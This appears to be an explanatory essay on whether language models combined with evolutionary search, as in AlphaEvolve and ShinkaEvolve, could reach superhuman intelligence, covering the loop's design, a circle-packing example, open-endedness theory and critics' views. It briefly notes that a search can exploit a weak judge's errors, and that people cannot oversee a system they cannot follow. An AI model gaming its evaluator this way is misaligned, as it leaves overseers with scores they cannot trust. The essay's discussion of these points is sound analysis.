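# Could language models combined with evolutionary search reach superhuman intelligence?

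## What the claim is and how the combination works

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Evolutionary search repeatedly varies existing candidates, scores them, and builds the next candidates from those it keeps. Since 2022, researchers have combined the two by having the language model write the new candidates, which are usually computer programs. Separate code scores them, and the high scorers go back into the model's input as material for the next attempt. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are the best-known systems of this type.

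The claim is that a language model combined with evolutionary search could reach a superhuman intelligence that a language model alone could not reach at any size. The reasoning is that a model learns from what people have written, so it mostly reproduces what people already know, while a search keeps whatever scores well, whether or not people already know it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), saying that the model covers existing knowledge and some search process on top of it has to find what is new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) went further in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They hold that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning roughly that its outputs keep surprising an observer who can still learn from them, and that systems built on large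 pre-trained models offer a path to such an AI.

Neither version singles out evolution. Hassabis named Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method in the Go program AlphaGo, as another way to do the search. He also doubted that adding naive search to a model would be enough to produce a really good scientific conjecture.

The claim runs together three questions that need different evidence:

- Does the combination beat humans at particular tasks? A verified record settles this for the task in question.
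- Does the evolutionary part make the difference? A record cannot settle this, because the same model might have done as well by best-of-N sampling, which means drawing N candidates and keeping the best. Answering it takes a budget-matched comparison, a test in which every method gets the same number of model calls, tokens or dollars.
- Do the gains extend to general ability? A program that packs circles better than any mathematician may be useless for everything else.

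Narrow superhuman ability means outperforming the best humans on one task or a small family of tasks, while general superhuman ability means outperforming any human across a wide range of tasks. The "Levels of AGI" scale of Morris and colleagues makes a similar distinction. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, the top level means outperforming 100% of humans. The scale lists AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games) and Stockfish (chess) as narrow systems at that level, and marks general superintelligence as "not yet achieved". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a much higher standard, reserving the word superintelligence for a system that outperforms large collectives of experts in virtually every domain. They suggest comparing such a system with tens of thousands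 of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

### Language models and scaling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a neural network computes a probability for every possible next token; the program draws one, appends it, and repeats. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that came next in a huge body of human text and code. After training the weights usually stay fixed, but the output depends heavily on the prompt, the text given to the model. If the prompt contains a few examples, a capable model tends to continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the combination with evolutionary search relies on it.

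Scaling means increasing one or more of the following: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the computation used for training, and test-time compute, which is the computation a trained model uses when it runs. A model uses more test-time compute when it writes out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. They attribute roughly another factor of 3 to more efficient algorithms, and so conservatively estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past results, have predicted well how performance improves with compute over a limited range, though the simple curves break down in some cases.

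"Scaling alone" is ambiguous, because evolutionary search is a way of using test-time compute. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) classify it this way in *ShinkaEvolve*, which describes an open-source system from the company Sakana AI. So the claim is meaningful only if the evolutionary loop achieves something with a given amount of compute that longer reasoning or more samples would not.

### Why random mutation breaks programs

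A classical evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often strings of bits or lists of numbers. A fitness function gives each one a score. The algorithm discards poor candidates and makes new ones by mutation (a random change to one parent) or crossover (a random mixture of two or more). It repeats this for many generations. Random operators take almost no computation, as noted in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026), so a classical algorithm can run millions of evaluations that each take little computation.

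Programs are hard to evolve through random mutation. A small change to code often changes a program's behaviour completely, whereas a small change to a neural network's weights usually has a small effect. Most random edits to code produce something that does not run. There are also far too many possible edits, and *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) describes character-level mutation as a combinatorial explosion. Researchers in genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves programs, have coped by choosing in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution may use, which limits the programs that can emerge.

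Useful changes to code also tend to require several edits at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a random edit has a one in a hundred chance of fixing a particular bug. The chance of fixing five independent bugs at once is then one in ten billion. If the program fails its tests until all five are fixed, selection cannot favor versions that fix only some of them.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues measured this effect in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They put up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor) into a short function that adds four input bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They counted how often a single mutation produced a working function. The success rate of standard random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five it failed in all 100,000 tries. A language model with 300 million parameters, small even for 2022,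 could fix all five in one step.

That model was a diff model, trained on edits that programmers had made to code on the code-sharing site GitHub and the short messages describing those edits. Given a file and a message, the model predicts the edit. To get a mutation, Lehman and colleagues gave it a vague message such as "Small change to make_walker function" and let it write the edit. The resulting edits resemble what a programmer might try, so far more of them produce working code.

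The bug-fixing test is good evidence that a language model improves evolution. Because the test involved no selection, it doesn't show whether evolution improves a language model.

Each call to a language model takes time and money, so a search can make far fewer changes than it could with a simpler operator. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* treats the main design problem as how to divide the calls between writing from scratch, mutating one candidate, and recombining several. The model's edits may also drift towards structures that were common in its training data, which would narrow the search when the claim depends on a wide one. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines what happens when a model mutates a program repeatedly without selection.

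### From better mutation to a full loop

In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues used the diff model inside an evolutionary algorithm. The task was to design robots in Sodarace, a two-dimensional simulation where robots are made of point masses and oscillating springs and are scored by how far they travel. Each candidate was a Python program that output a robot.

The archive used MAP-Elites, a method introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It divides the possible designs into a grid, with one cell for each type, and keeps only the best design in each cell. A new design is added if its cell is empty or if it beats the design already there, so a short, heavy robot never competes with a tall, light one. In Sodarace, the grid had 12 steps each for height, width and mass, for a total of 1,728 cells.

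The system started from a few simple hand-written designs and used just over a million evaluations in each run. It produced hundreds of thousands of working programs in a domain that the model had never seen in training. Lehman and colleagues wrote that neither conventional evolution nor the model alone could have generated anything close to this. That is an early statement of the claim about the evolutionary part, and it needs a budget-matched comparison to support it.

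Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, showed that the operator needs no special model and hardly any instructions. They pasted several parents into a prompt, let an ordinary language model continue the pattern, and treated the continuation as offspring. They define a variation operator as a function g that turns a set of parents X into a probability distribution over children, from which a child x is drawn: x ~ g(X). This is called mutation when there is one parent and crossover when there are more. A language model comes close to looking for what good parents have in common, which conventional operators do not explicitly do. It does this through in-context learning, since the most likely continuation of a list of good candidates is another candidate of the same sort. The method worked on bit strings, equations, English sentences, image prompts and Python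 code.

### The loop step by step

Later systems differ in detail but share the same parts. The proposer is the language model that writes new candidates. The evaluator scores them, and can be a program, a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a judge. The harness is the code around the model that selects which earlier candidates to give it and allocates the budget. A rollout is one call to the proposer that yields one candidate.

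Before a run, a person supplies the evaluator and a starting program, which can be very crude. In AlphaEvolve, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, functions that return constants are enough, and the person also marks which blocks of code may change. Then the loop runs:

1. The archive holds earlier candidates with their code, their scores and any other output from the evaluator.
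2. The harness draws a parent from the archive, plus a few other programs as "inspirations".
3. It assembles a prompt from the task description, the inspirations with their scores, the parent's code, and a request for an improvement.
4. The proposer returns an edit, typically a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place. Applying the edit to the parent gives a new candidate.
5. The evaluator runs the candidate and scores it. Where full tests are expensive, AlphaEvolve can try cheap ones first and drop the failures.
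6. The harness updates the archive, and the next round draws from the new contents.

How greedy the second step should be is a real design choice. One of the rules in ShinkaEvolve ranks the programs by score and gives the program of rank rᵢ the probability

pᵢ = rᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ rⱼ^(−α).

With three programs and α = 1, the best program has a 6/11 chance of becoming the parent, the second-best 3/11 and the third 2/11. With α = 0, every program has the same chance. As α grows, the best program's chance approaches 1 and the search becomes plain hill-climbing. This is close to the sequential form of best-of-N sampling, which repeatedly draws samples, keeps the best and continues from there. Another rule multiplies a term for the score by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of children a program already has, so that programs with few children are also chosen.

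Weaker programs are worth keeping because one of them may contain an idea that becomes useful later. Islands serve the same purpose as MAP-Elites. The harness splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally copies a program from one group to another. The separation prevents an early leader from taking over the whole population before alternatives have had time to develop. AlphaEvolve's archive draws on both methods.

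Correctness depends mostly on the evaluator, so the model's proposals can be wrong nearly all the time as long as the scoring is sound. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli, a research leader at Google DeepMind, called the model's hallucinations an asset in this setting, since a few turned out to be new insights. Relying on an evaluator also restricts the subject matter. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company's announcement of the system, limits its use to problems whose solution can be described as an algorithm and verified automatically.

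### A worked example: packing circles

A standard test problem is to place 26 circles, which may differ in size, in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If circle i has centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the task is to maximise r₁ + … + r₂₆ while keeping every circle inside the square (xᵢ and yᵢ both lie between rᵢ and 1 − rᵢ) and preventing overlap (the centres of any two circles i and j are at least rᵢ + rⱼ apart). A computer can check an answer almost instantly, since there are only 325 pairs of circles, but good answers are hard to find because many arrangements that small shifts cannot improve are still not the best.

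Here is how one line of descent might go. The first two scores follow from simple geometry; the rest are invented for illustration.

The starting program puts a circle of radius 1/12 in each of 26 cells of a six-by-six grid, so the radii add up to a score of about 2.167. The harness prompts the model with this program to get improved versions. One rollout enlarges every circle by a tenth without moving any, which makes neighbouring circles overlap, so the evaluator rejects the result and nothing enters the archive. Another rollout switches to a five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1, which add up to 2.5, and fits the 26th circle into the gap between four of them. Its radius can be 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, which raises the score to 2.541. On a different island, a program that staggers its rows like a honeycomb reaches only 2.48 but stays in the archive.

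In the second generation, the program that scored 2.541 becomes the parent, and a migrated copy of the honeycomb program serves as inspiration. The model's edit starts from staggered rows, keeps the trick of filling gaps with small circles, and adds a routine that shifts the centres slightly and recalculates the largest radii that fit. The new program scores 2.60. In the third generation, an edit wraps that routine in a loop that tries several starting layouts and returns the best result, which raises the score to 2.63. The candidate is now a small search program rather than a description of an arrangement.

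Real runs end similarly. *EvoAlloc* (2026) prints an evolved program that tries five starting layouts, improves each with up to 35,000 steps of simulated annealing (random moves under an acceptance rule that grows stricter), refines the result, computes the largest radii for the final centres, and keeps the best of the five. Over ShinkaEvolve's 150-generation run, results improved quickly at first, then slowly as more sophisticated optimisation methods appeared in the code, and finally through small refinements.

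The best results differ only slightly. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives the best value before these systems as 2.634, AlphaEvolve's as 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve's as 2.63598. AlphaEvolve therefore improved on the older figure by about 0.07%. AlphaEvolve's checker allows no overlap, ShinkaEvolve's allows one ten-millionth, and that of OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, allows one millionth. These tolerances change the total only in the fifth decimal place or beyond, which is too little to account for either improvement, though ignoring them could still lead someone to misjudge a near-tie. ShinkaEvolve also reports its value under a strict check.

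People supply hints as well as the evaluator. In its prompt for this problem, *Helix* (2026) gives the model AlphaEvolve's score as a target and tells it that dense regions often follow hexagonal patterns and that the best arrangements often need circles of different sizes. A model with those hints has a large advantage over one given only the problem, and the final score does not show how much of the result came from the hints and how much from the search.

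### What the loop can evolve

Novikov and colleagues write that, even for one problem, the search can vary the raw answer itself, a function that constructs the answer, or a search algorithm that looks for it. They suspect that constructor functions suit problems with highly symmetric solutions and that evolved search algorithms do better on irregular ones. In all these cases, the language model does not change during the run. The run produces one good program for one problem, so such results bear on narrow ability far more than on general ability.

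The same loop can instead search for improvements to the AI system itself. Because prompts are text, a model can mutate them, and it can also mutate the code of an agent, a program that calls a language model several times and combines the replies. Such improvements could in principle carry over to tasks that the evaluator never scored. The search can also change the model's weights. Classical algorithms can mutate weights directly because small changes do little damage. Lehman and colleagues changed them indirectly, by training the diff model further on edits that MAP-Elites had accepted in earlier runs. The retrained model did much better at the same robot-design task.

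## The theoretical case for and against

The fullest theoretical argument for the combination comes from Hughes and colleagues, whose 2024 position paper reasons from a definition and from earlier systems and reports no new experiments. They write about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, with language models as the main example. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

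1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Human societies keep discovering new knowledge and technology, so a superhuman AI must be able to do so too. That makes it open-ended.
2. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended.
3. Training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to change this, and progress from scaling that kind of training alone "will soon plateau".
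4. Open-ended algorithms already exist, some of them evolutionary, but each works only in a narrow domain. Foundation models can supply the variation and selection that would let such algorithms work in any domain.
5. Combining the two is therefore a path to superhuman AI, and perhaps only a few steps remain.

### What "open-ended" means

The definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be programs, game strategies or scientific papers, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, meaning the size of their error when they have seen the first t artifacts and predict artifact number T. E[…] is the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

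- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that an observer who stopped learning at any point would always eventually see something more surprising than anything so far. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who follows another lab's papers. Later papers are increasingly hard to predict from what the student knows today, but reading the earlier ones makes them easier to predict.

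A television that shows random noise fails the test because it produces no novelty. Suppose each pixel takes one of four colours with equal probability. Once the observer has worked out those odds, the best forecast gives each colour a probability of one quarter, which means a loss of two bits per pixel on the usual logarithmic measure. The loss is the same for every future frame, so although the frames look different, none is expected to be more surprising than another.

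If someone keeps changing the channel, and each new channel has arbitrary odds, every change can bring a surprise. But the next channel can't be predicted from the old ones, so the system is not learnable. A system meets both conditions if its later products are surprising but build on the earlier ones.

The conditions require surprise to increase but set no minimum for the increase, which makes them weaker than they look. If the expected losses on successive artifacts were 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each would exceed the last, but none would ever reach 2. An endless series of artifacts could therefore count as novel even if the increases in surprise shrank toward zero. The conditions account for usefulness only through the observer's choice of loss, which determines which features of an artifact the observer is trying to predict.

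### Does superhuman ability require open-endedness?

Neither condition refers to how well the system performs any task. A research lab can be open-ended without being superhuman, so open-endedness is not sufficient for superhuman ability. Hughes and colleagues claim only that it is necessary, but their own discussion of Go raises a problem for that claim.

They consider an average player who watches AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. At some point in its training, the program's style becomes so unusual that this player can no longer learn from it. The program has stopped being open-ended for that player because it got better. The same could happen to all of humanity with a sufficiently advanced AI, which would fail the learnability condition for human observers but still be superhuman.

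Hughes and colleagues treat this possibility mainly as a safety problem, because people cannot oversee a system they cannot follow and would struggle to use it. That is a good reason to want a superhuman AI to be open-ended for human observers, but it doesn't show that a superhuman AI has to be.

Choosing a different observer does not fix the claim. An oracle that already knows perfect play in Go would never find AlphaZero novel, so AlphaZero is not open-ended for that observer. The paper also allows a system to be its own observer. But if any observer will do, calling superhuman AI open-ended barely restricts what it could be like.

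Strictly, the conditions apply to an infinite sequence, so Hughes and colleagues add a version with a finite time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its behaviour stayed novel for about a month of training and then began to level off. A superhuman AI would need a horizon long enough to discover more than people do, and the definition does not specify how long that is.

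The informal version of the premise is easier to defend. If "a wide range of tasks" includes research, then a system that cannot make discoveries is not superhuman across that range. This is nearly true by definition and does not depend on the formal version.

### Is a model trained on fixed data stuck?

The argument that the model is stuck relies on the noisy television example. Since the model learned the distribution of its training data, an observer could in principle learn it too. The model's outputs would then be random draws from a distribution the observer already knows.

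Hughes and colleagues point out two gaps in their own argument. Companies periodically retrain their models on new data, so the data are not really fixed. A model's output also depends on its prompt, so a surrounding system could use the prompt to recombine ideas while an outside check determines which combinations are valid. Such a system is almost exactly the evolutionary loop, which explains how AlphaEvolve could produce something new even though its model's weights never change during a run.

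The argument also assumes a highly idealised observer who can model the whole training set. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person who reads ever more difficult Wikipedia articles in a sensible order. The text is fixed, but it would seem open-ended to the reader until their memory filled up. A fixed language model could presumably seem open-ended to a person for longer than a lifetime. Hughes and colleagues reply that the limits show up in narrower areas such as planning, but the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and tested much weaker models than today's.

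They give two more reasons to expect a plateau. High-quality text may run out, and existing text mostly records finished discoveries. It seldom records the false starts and changes of mind that led to them, which a model would need to learn how to discover things. They concede that a sufficient dataset must be possible in principle, because any superhuman AI will have consumed some total amount of data by the time it exists. But they claim that nobody could efficiently collect it in advance. They think it would be faster to generate the data as the system runs, by proposing hypotheses, testing them and recording the results.

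This claim compares two costs, and they estimate neither. Models have kept improving since 2024, but that is a poor test of the prediction because their training has also changed. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, companies increasingly add a stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on tasks such as coding and proofs, where a program can check the answer. Most of the models' knowledge still comes from human text, but they no longer learn from passive data alone.

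### What models add to evolution

Open-ended algorithms before language models tended to run out of new challenges. POET, a system from 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. It sometimes moves an agent from one course to another, and some agents eventually cross courses that agents trained directly on those courses could not. But the settings that describe a course allow only a limited range of terrain, so POET stops producing anything new once its agents can cross all of it.

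Enlarging the space of possibilities does not solve this by itself, because nearly everything in a very large space is uninteresting. Hughes and colleagues think language models can find the interesting possibilities. A model trained on human writing has learned some of what people find interesting, and it can write a variation on almost anything that people can put into text. It could therefore handle both parts of evolutionary search, producing variants and selecting which ones to pursue.

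There is good evidence for the first half of the argument, that language models can produce useful variants where random operators struggle. Lehman and colleagues showed this in a bug-fixing test, and Meyerson and colleagues showed it in crossover experiments.

The second half is less well supported. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a program scores the candidates and the model selects nothing. When a model is the judge, its judgments come from the same texts as its proposals. It could easily dismiss an idea that most experts would have dismissed, which is a problem if the search is meant to find what people have missed. A search can also exploit a weak judge's errors. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that extending code evolution beyond specific domains remains an open problem.

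A later version of the argument relies less on the model's judgment. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) reports a talk in which Edward Hughes described AlphaGo's method as one case of a general cycle of conjecture, experiment, analysis and theory-building. He proposed a "Popperian" AI, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its theories. In this design, the language model proposes theories that could be refuted and writes experiments to test them. Scoring theories by experimental results is sounder than relying on the model's opinion, but it limits the method to questions that are practical to test.

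### Why keeping partial progress helps

The argument for selection over repeatedly asking the model rests on a short calculation. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and each attempt has a 1% chance of getting any given step right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right in one attempt is one in ten billion, so one-shot sampling takes about ten billion attempts on average.

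Now suppose the evaluator can tell when one more step is right, and the harness keeps that step while the model works on the next. Each step takes 100 attempts on average, so all five take about 500. For k steps with probability p each, one-shot sampling needs about 1/pᵏ attempts and stepwise selection needs about k/p. In this example, one-shot sampling needs about 20 million times as many attempts as stepwise selection.

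The calculation assumes that partial progress can be scored. If only a complete solution raises the score, the search again needs 10¹⁰ attempts. In an intermediate case, suppose the score rises when steps 1 and 2 are both in place, then when steps 3 and 4 are, and finally when step 5 is. Each pair takes about 10,000 attempts and the last step about 100, so the total is about 20,100. That is about forty times as many as when the score rises at every step, but still far fewer than one-shot sampling needs.

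It also assumes there are no dead ends. Suppose half of the steps that raise the score lead to a place from which the search can never reach a solution. A greedy search gets stuck after one bad choice, and a run has only a 1 in 32 chance of making five good ones. If the harness abandons each run after 1,000 attempts and starts again, it needs at most about 33,000 attempts on average to succeed. A system can therefore survive dead ends if it has some way to back out of them, which is the purpose of an archive or a set of islands. Hughes and colleagues draw on an older argument by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal, so a search that scores candidates by their closeness to the goal would discard them.

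The advantage of stepwise selection depends heavily on how good the model is. If a better model raises the chance of each step from 0.01 to 0.5, a five-step problem takes 32 attempts with one-shot sampling and 10 with stepwise selection, so the loop is hardly worth running. On a 50-step problem, the same model needs about 10¹⁵ attempts with one-shot sampling and about 100 with stepwise selection. Scaling the model therefore shrinks the advantage on any given problem, and problems must be longer before the advantage matters. If the model would never propose some necessary step, neither method works.

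One-shot sampling is also a rather weak baseline, because a model that reasons at length can already accumulate progress within a single attempt by writing down a partial result, checking it and building on it. The calculation also involves no population or crossover, so it supports the sequential form of best-of-N sampling as much as it supports evolution. Any further advantage of evolution must come from handling dead ends better or combining the strengths of different candidates.

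### The analogy with AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo is the usual precedent for combining a learned model with search. A neural network proposed promising moves, a search explored where they led, and the network then learned from the results. Hughes and colleagues note that AlphaGo came to play moves that human professionals would rarely have considered but that beat the best of them. Professionals could study these games and improve, but the program kept finding strategies that beat them. In the analogy, the language model replaces the network and the evolutionary loop replaces the look-ahead search.

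The analogy with Go supports the idea that a model and a search can together go beyond human play, but it leaves out several things that made Go easy. The program could determine the winner from the rules without error and with very little computation, so it could play as many games as its makers could pay for. The rules also limited the search to legal moves. Hughes and colleagues say that self-play of this kind cannot by itself discover science or technology that requires insights from several fields.

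Another difference is that AlphaGo's network was trained on the results of its search and then suggested better moves, which improved the next search. In a typical AlphaEvolve run, the model does not change. All the improvement is stored in the archive, so the next problem starts with the same model. An evolutionary loop that also retrained its model, as Lehman and colleagues did, would be more like AlphaGo.

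AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish without training on any examples of chess games, according to Transformer. If a system can reach superhuman play with no human data, the language model may be unnecessary. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's reinforcement learning research until 2026, has taken something like this view and raised more than a billion dollars for a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience without imitation. Hughes and colleagues would answer that the rules of Go narrow the search, and that outside games something else has to narrow it. They propose human knowledge, in the form of a language model. The disagreement is over whether experience alone can give an agent enough guidance where there are no such rules.

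Even in a game with perfect scoring, beating the best humans did not mean playing well in every situation. Researchers later searched for strategies that would beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, and found some simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues mention this as a reminder that a system can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without covering the whole space of strategies.

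### Evolution as an existence proof

Natural evolution produced the human brain through random variation and selection, without a designer or any understanding of the goal. So this type of search can produce general intelligence, and engineers might hope to make it much faster by replacing random mutation with a language model's informed edits.

The difficulty is the size of the original search. Three billion years is about 10¹⁷ seconds, so a full rerun would take 10¹⁷ times the computation needed to simulate one second of life on Earth. Some forecasters use a smaller estimate, known as an evolution anchor. They estimate the computation that all nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history and treat it as a rough ceiling on what finding general intelligence by search would require. But that total leaves out the environment, including the weather, predators, rivals and everything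 else that determined which organisms survived. The search would need more computation than the estimate if a low-compute simulation cannot replace that environment, but it could need far less if engineers can skip most of what evolution did.

An observer-selection effect also weakens the argument from evolution. In a large enough universe, intelligent observers will exist whether intelligence evolves on one habitable planet in ten or one in a billion billion, and all of them will find that they evolved. Our existence is therefore weak evidence of how hard the search was. Evolution might have needed extraordinary luck, which a rerun would not reproduce.

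Other intelligent animals partly answer this objection. Octopuses and crows solve novel problems, and their abilities evolved largely independently of ours. Human observers could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect does not explain why octopuses are clever. These animals suggest that moderate intelligence evolves fairly readily once animals with nervous systems exist. They are much weaker evidence about the earlier steps that all animals share, or about the last step to human reasoning.

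Even taken at face value, biological evolution is a precedent only for human-level intelligence. That intelligence may be general because survival in a changing world rewarded animals that could cope with many different problems. A loop that scores circle packing rewards only circle packing, so an evolutionary loop would probably need a much broader evaluator before anyone could expect it to produce broad ability.

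In a November 2025 interview titled *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that pre-training (the initial training on huge amounts of text) plays the part of evolution. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, saw some likeness but thought evolution might have an edge. He recalled a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that evolution may have built into people a simple and robust sense of how well things are going, and he was unsure whether a model could get the same thing from text.

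### Is human ability a ceiling for imitation?

Many people who expect scaling to fall short think a model trained to imitate human text will level off somewhere near human ability. They attribute the fast progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to better imitation of people, and they expect it to slow once the imitation is good, because the data contain no examples of superhuman work. They therefore think it is a mistake to extrapolate the trend far past human level. They usually allow that training on task success, or code that organises many calls to the model, could take it further, so their argument is mostly a reason to combine language models with evolutionary search.

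In the best-known reply, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, if a web page lists the product of two large primes followed by the primes, the person who wrote it only had to multiply, but a model would have to factor the product to predict what comes next. Likewise, predicting the results section of a scientific paper would require knowing the experiment's outcome, which the researchers had to learn by running it. Human mistakes are also harder to predict than to make, because foreseeing exactly which errors a person will make requires understanding more than that person does.

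If this is right, the training objective keeps rewarding improvement well beyond human ability, and the claim that a model alone could never reach superhuman intelligence is wrong. Search might still be more efficient. But rewarding an ability does not guarantee that training will produce it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not manage to recover two large primes from their product. Several commenters objected that he moved from a true statement about the training task to a stronger one about what models are. One said that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice, since companies were no longer training only on human text.

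A model can also have abilities that it doesn't show. A perfect predictor asked to continue an ordinary scientist's notes would write what that scientist would have written, including the errors, even if it understood more. An evaluator is one way to draw out that extra understanding, because the search loop keeps the continuation that scores best, even if no human was likely to write it.

Prime factoring also shows the limits of the loop. One division is enough to check a proposed factor with certainty, but it doesn't measure how close a wrong guess is, so there is no partial progress to keep. Evolving the factors would therefore be hopeless, but evolving a factoring program might not be. The evaluator could score each program by the largest number it can factor in a minute, which would reward small improvements.

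Models can also exceed the people they learned from in a more modest way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can cause this. Temperature, τ, is a setting that changes an option's probability from pᵢ to pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ), so a low temperature favours options that were already likely.

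For example, suppose that in some position the players choose the best move 60% of the time and each of two blunders 20% of the time. A model that imitates them faithfully would also choose the best move 60% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature τ to 0.5 raises this to 0.36/0.44, or 82%, and the rate approaches 100% as τ approaches 0. Favouring the most popular move removes the blunders because the players choose the best move more often than any single blunder.

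Lowering the temperature backfires when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to a common mistake and 20% to each of two other moves, one of which is the best. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of the best move from 20% to 9%. A discovery is usually something that few people would have proposed, so low-temperature sampling tends to suppress it. A search with an evaluator can pick out a move with a 20% chance, or even a 1% chance, because it selects by score. I think this is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a search to find things that a model's favoured answers leave out.

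Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of errors skill denoising and add two other ways for a model to surpass its sources: selecting the right expert's skill for each question, and generalising to questions that none of the experts could answer. They studied these with simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial body of facts, and identified aspects of diversity in the training data that help. Generalisation would take a model furthest beyond its sources, but experiments with simulated experts cannot show how far it goes in science.

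Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* raises a different objection to the ceiling. It argues that people predict their next sensations at the same level of description at which a language model predicts tokens. Knowing what a system was optimised to predict therefore does not settle what kind of thinking it ends up doing. This undercuts the inference from "it only predicts text" to a limit at human level, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model will pass that level.

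### LeCun, Cao and Sutskever on what is missing

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong foundation. Transformer quotes him as saying that "just by scaling LLMs" will not get us to human-level AI. A language model predicts the next word, whereas his alternative, JEPA, learns to predict compressed descriptions of what it sees, which leave out irrelevant detail. A second part would act, observe the consequences and learn from them. The system is meant to have a world model, an internal picture of cause and effect that lets it predict the results of its actions before taking them. Meta used a version of this design to build a robot controller that learned to move objects it had not seen before.

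If LeCun is right that language models have a poor grasp of cause and effect, wrapping one in an evolutionary loop helps less than it seems to. The loop can make up for that weakness only where proposals are quick and easy to test, as they are with code. In areas that require understanding physical or social consequences, most of the model's proposals would fail, and each would be slow and difficult to test.

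The evidence on whether language models form world models is mixed. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody showed it the board or the rules, but its internal activity came to represent the board, and it used that representation to play. In a more recent study, a model learned to give almost flawless driving directions for New York, though its implicit map of the city contained many impossible streets. A language model can evidently predict well whether or not its world model is accurate. Evolutionary search pushes a model toward unfamiliar cases, where an inaccurate world model would do the most damage.

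Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a dense net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has holes. He believes that models with fixed weights can recombine what they know but cannot invent truly new concepts, so his company adds a symbolic reasoning system to supply them. The company says that in an early demonstration its platform designed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got designs that looked similar to their untrained eyes. Scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades. Similarly, an impressive result from an evolutionary system does not prove that the evolutionary search produced it.

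Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that the field was returning to an "age of research", but with much bigger computers. Pre-training data are finite, and he doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what models can do. He later clarified that scaling would keep delivering improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). So he agrees with Hughes and colleagues that scale is not enough, but disagrees with their prediction of a plateau.

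One of Sutskever's suggestions is to use value functions, which estimate during a task whether it is going well. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and it learns nothing until then. A value function gives earlier feedback, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says that anything they make possible is also possible without them, only more slowly. In the idealised five-step problem, training without one takes twenty million times as many attempts.

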